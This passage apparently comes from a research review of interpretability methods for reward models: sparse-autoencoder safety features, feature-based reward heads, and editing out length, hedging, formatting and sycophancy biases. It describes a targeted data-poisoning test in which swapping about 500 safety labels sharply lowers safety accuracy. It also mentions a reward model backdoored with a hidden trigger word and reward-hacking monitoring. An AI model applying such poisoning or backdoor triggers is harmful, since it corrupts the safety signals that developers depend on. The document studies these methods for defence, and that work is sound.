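In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then used an autoencoder to look for features related to safety. The autoencoder read activations three quarters of the way through the network and had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

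To find the relevant features, they added up each feature's strength over all the chosen responses (S⁺) and over all the rejected ones (S⁻), then computed

s = (S⁺ − S⁻) / (S⁺ + S⁻ + C).

The constant C, the average of S⁺ + S⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that it rated 5.

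They then used these features to rank the preference pairs by how much safer the chosen response looked than the rejected one. In the poisoning test, they swapped the labels of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Labels swapped | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
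| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5%, at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5%, by reward margin | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Using safety features to choose which labels to swap reduced safety accuracy the most and did not reduce chat accuracy. Swapping only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%.

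In the denoising test, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pairs instead. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy to 94.2% and 96.5%, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% for random removal. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may be noise, because swapping 0.5% of the labels at random, which should not help, raised the smaller model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points.

The poisoning test is good evidence that the 32 features pick out pairs that teach a reward model about safety, but weaker evidence that the features explain the model's scores. Shi and colleagues compared their selection with random choice and with reward margins, but a simple text classifier that recognised refusals of harmful requests might have selected similar pairs.

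### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the autoencoder part of the reward model, a design they call SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers and the decoder, and attached a new reward head directly to the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

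The remaining layers and the weights w were then trained on 80,000 preference pairs, with the encoder frozen. The features account for the whole score because they are the head's only input. But this training also changes the layers below the encoder, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not require the features to stay easy to interpret.

The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The best other model in the comparison, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5. The comparison left out the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, one of which led the leaderboard in early 2026. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so pretraining the autoencoder helped.

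They also tested whether changing one weight would change the scores predictably. They picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. Changing a weight affects only the responses that activate its feature, so the test mainly confirms that this feature is active on safe responses and rarely elsewhere. The published pair of score distributions doesn't show how many rankings changed.

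### Removing a known bias from the reward head

Developers can also edit a finished reward model without an autoencoder. *One Bias After Another* takes pairs of texts that differ in one attribute, such as an answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure", and averages the activations of each kind. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The method then removes that direction from every final activation:

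h′ = h − (p·h)p

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward head instead. With one direction and full strength, the two methods are identical, because

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

For example, if w = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), moving one unit along p adds 2 points to the score. The edited head is (0.8, −0.6), and the same move adds nothing. But if accuracy corresponds to the direction (1, 0), which overlaps with p, its effect on the score falls from 2 to 0.8, so the edit also makes the reward model less sensitive to accuracy.

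The five reward models in *One Bias After Another* all preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the hedging direction significantly reduced this bias, and the method also worked for length and answer-position biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was less effective against sycophancy and preferences for particular language models' styles, plausibly because those biases are entangled with signs of quality and don't lie along one direction.

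HARVE learns its directions from pairs of responses that are similar in length and structure, except that one contains a deliberate flaw, such as a missing caveat in legal advice. For each of eight reward models, the researchers targeted the three or four types of flaw that the model handled worst. Average accuracy on new pairs with those flaws rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% after further training that included the same examples. The gain is given as 21 points in the paper's summary, slightly less than its table implies. Accuracy on other types of flaw stayed at about 80%.

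Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, extended this work in *BiasReducer*. They prepare a separate edit of the reward head for each of several named attributes, then choose which edits to apply to a new dataset based on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit changes the scores. Choosing edits this way requires no preference labels. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

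They also trained each of two policies with the same reward model, before and after editing it. With the unedited model, one policy's average response grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited model, it grew only to 285, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses slightly higher in quality. The other policy's responses were of equal quality with both versions, but less verbose and less sycophantic with the edited one. This is useful evidence that such edits can affect a policy's behaviour as intended. It doesn't rule out that the edits strengthened some other bias, the substitution problem that Lamparth and colleagues described.

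### Suppressing neurons and features in earlier layers

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) proposed CIRM, a method that estimates what the scores would be if two responses were equal in length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. CIRM finds the neurons (individual numbers inside the network) whose activity correlates most strongly with each of these, then fixes those neurons at their median values for every response.

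The researchers edited 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 0.085% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 89.0% to 89.1% in the smaller model and from 86.7% to 86.8% in the larger. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each character raised the larger model's accuracy to 89.7%. But on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, that penalty lowered the larger model's accuracy from 88% to 82% where the correct response was also the better formatted one, a loss that CIRM avoided.

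In the larger model, CIRM did not reduce the biases it targeted. To produce training data, the model scored five responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Leaving out ties, the highest-scoring response was longer in 63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after, and it had more bold text in 67.1% before and 68.3% after. The edit worked better in the smaller model, where the share of pairs in which the highest-scoring response was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. Policies trained on either edited model's choices usually did slightly better on a test of general helpfulness.

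In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed autoencoder features instead of neurons. They wrote 500 responses with and without Markdown formatting, such as bold type and headings, and picked the ten features whose strength rose most consistently with the formatting. They set those features to zero and passed the reconstructed activations to the next layer. On RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer had the better formatting, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average across six reward models. It fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 when both had the same formatting.

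All of these methods need someone to name the bias or supply examples of it.

| Method | What it edits | Biases named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| *One Bias After Another* | last activation | length, hedging, answer position, sycophancy, model style |
| HARVE | reward head | three or four types of flaw per reward model |
| BiasReducer | reward head | length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, emoji |
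| CIRM | neurons | length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text |
| SteerRM | autoencoder features | Markdown formatting and, in a second test, politeness |

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that the factors behind people's intended preferences can be identified from data even when there is no stand-in for the unwanted factors. However, the method it proposes trains a new reward model and does not inspect an existing one.

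### Whether the labels are right

A feature's label is a guess based on the texts that activate it. Shi and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate 500 random features for their relevance to safety, and the two ratings were identical for over 80%. This supports GPT-4o's relevance ratings, but a feature can be relevant to safety and still have the wrong label.

Their top-ranked feature is a possible example. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But its contrast score was 0.59, so by the formula it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen responses, which are usually safer, as in the rejected ones. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harmful topics, including a careful refusal.

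Other labels are also imprecise. One SARM feature is labeled "ethical considerations", but the sentences that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." In SteerRM, a language model described one feature as marking key attributes of items or concepts, but Sun and colleagues concluded from the examples that it detects the asterisks around bold text.

Suppressing features is a stricter test. If SteerRM's ten features represented only formatting, removing them would not affect comparisons between responses with the same formatting. This was roughly true when SteerRM chose the features separately for each reward model. But when it applied the features found in one reward model to another, accuracy on these comparisons fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, so those features evidently represented more than formatting in the second model.

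### The solution-completeness confound

A feature can also separate good responses from bad ones without measuring what makes them good. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, then kept the features that best distinguished the two groups.

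After those features were projected into a simple map, the groups formed clean clusters. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping clusters and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.79. This separation alone does not show that the autoencoder had found features of good reasoning.

The researchers ran several checks before drawing that conclusion. On all 16,384 features, the silhouette score was only 0.005. Much of the separation therefore came from choosing features that separated the groups and then measuring the separation on the same data. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text showed no separation. However, a simple classifier based on word frequencies told good attempts from bad ones 75% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing.

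Even three facts about an attempt's form gave 70%: its length, whether its reasoning section ended properly, and whether it boxed a final answer. That figure varied widely across parts of the data. Of the good attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, not how well the model had reasoned.

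This was a small study of a language model, not a reward model, and its results come from single runs. But the same problem could affect SAFER and SARM, which also find features by comparing chosen and rejected responses that differ in many ways.

### The unexplained part and simpler baselines

SteerRM provides the clearest measurement of what an autoencoder misses. Before suppressing any features, Sun and colleagues replaced a reward model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded how much the score changed. In each of the first ten layers, the average change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size between two responses means the higher-scoring one is preferred 66% to 76% of the time. Some of the error may cancel when both responses in a pair shift in the same direction. The reconstruction was much worse in later layers,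 where the network's judgement of content should be most developed. The autoencoders were trained on the base language model, so ones trained on the reward model itself might do better.

The evidence on whether autoencoders beat simpler methods is mixed. Their best result comes from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which reworded pairs of responses until a reward model reversed its preference, then trained a small classifier to recognise the altered pairs. On one safety dataset, the classifier was 95% accurate with autoencoder features and 51% accurate, no better than guessing, with raw activations. Some of this advantage may come from extracting features at each token before averaging over the response, because averaging raw activations can hide a strong signal at a single token.

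When BiasReducer edited the reward head along its autoencoder's decoder directions for an attribute, accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by only about half a point. Editing along the direction in which activations varied with that attribute raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

Sun and colleagues found that suppressing features worked far better than subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, which reduced accuracy almost to chance. But they subtracted the same amount from every response, formatted or not. HARVE and *One Bias After Another* remove only as much of a direction as each response contains, and they worked well without an autoencoder.

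A developer may be able to look for biases without examining the network's internals. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search that uses only text. In RewardBench 2's preference pairs, the search found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals distinguished preferred from rejected responses, though no one had specified these features in advance. These are patterns in the data, and a particular reward model may or may not have learned them.

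### Finding unknown flaws and predicting policies

None of these studies reports using a reward model's features to find a flaw that accuracy and outside tests had missed, and none used the features to predict a policy's behavior before training the policy. The policy experiments with BiasReducer and CIRM came closest, but the researchers already knew which biases they wanted to reduce.

*One Bias After Another* reports two new biases, towards answer position and towards particular models' styles. The researchers found both by comparing scores, and looked inside the network only afterwards, to try to remove them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a reward model whose preferences reverse when the input contains a hidden trigger word. A classifier using autoencoder features identified inputs containing the trigger with 93% accuracy, but it had been trained on examples of such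 inputs. The researchers suggest monitoring these kinds of features during policy training to catch reward hacking early, but they have not yet tested this.
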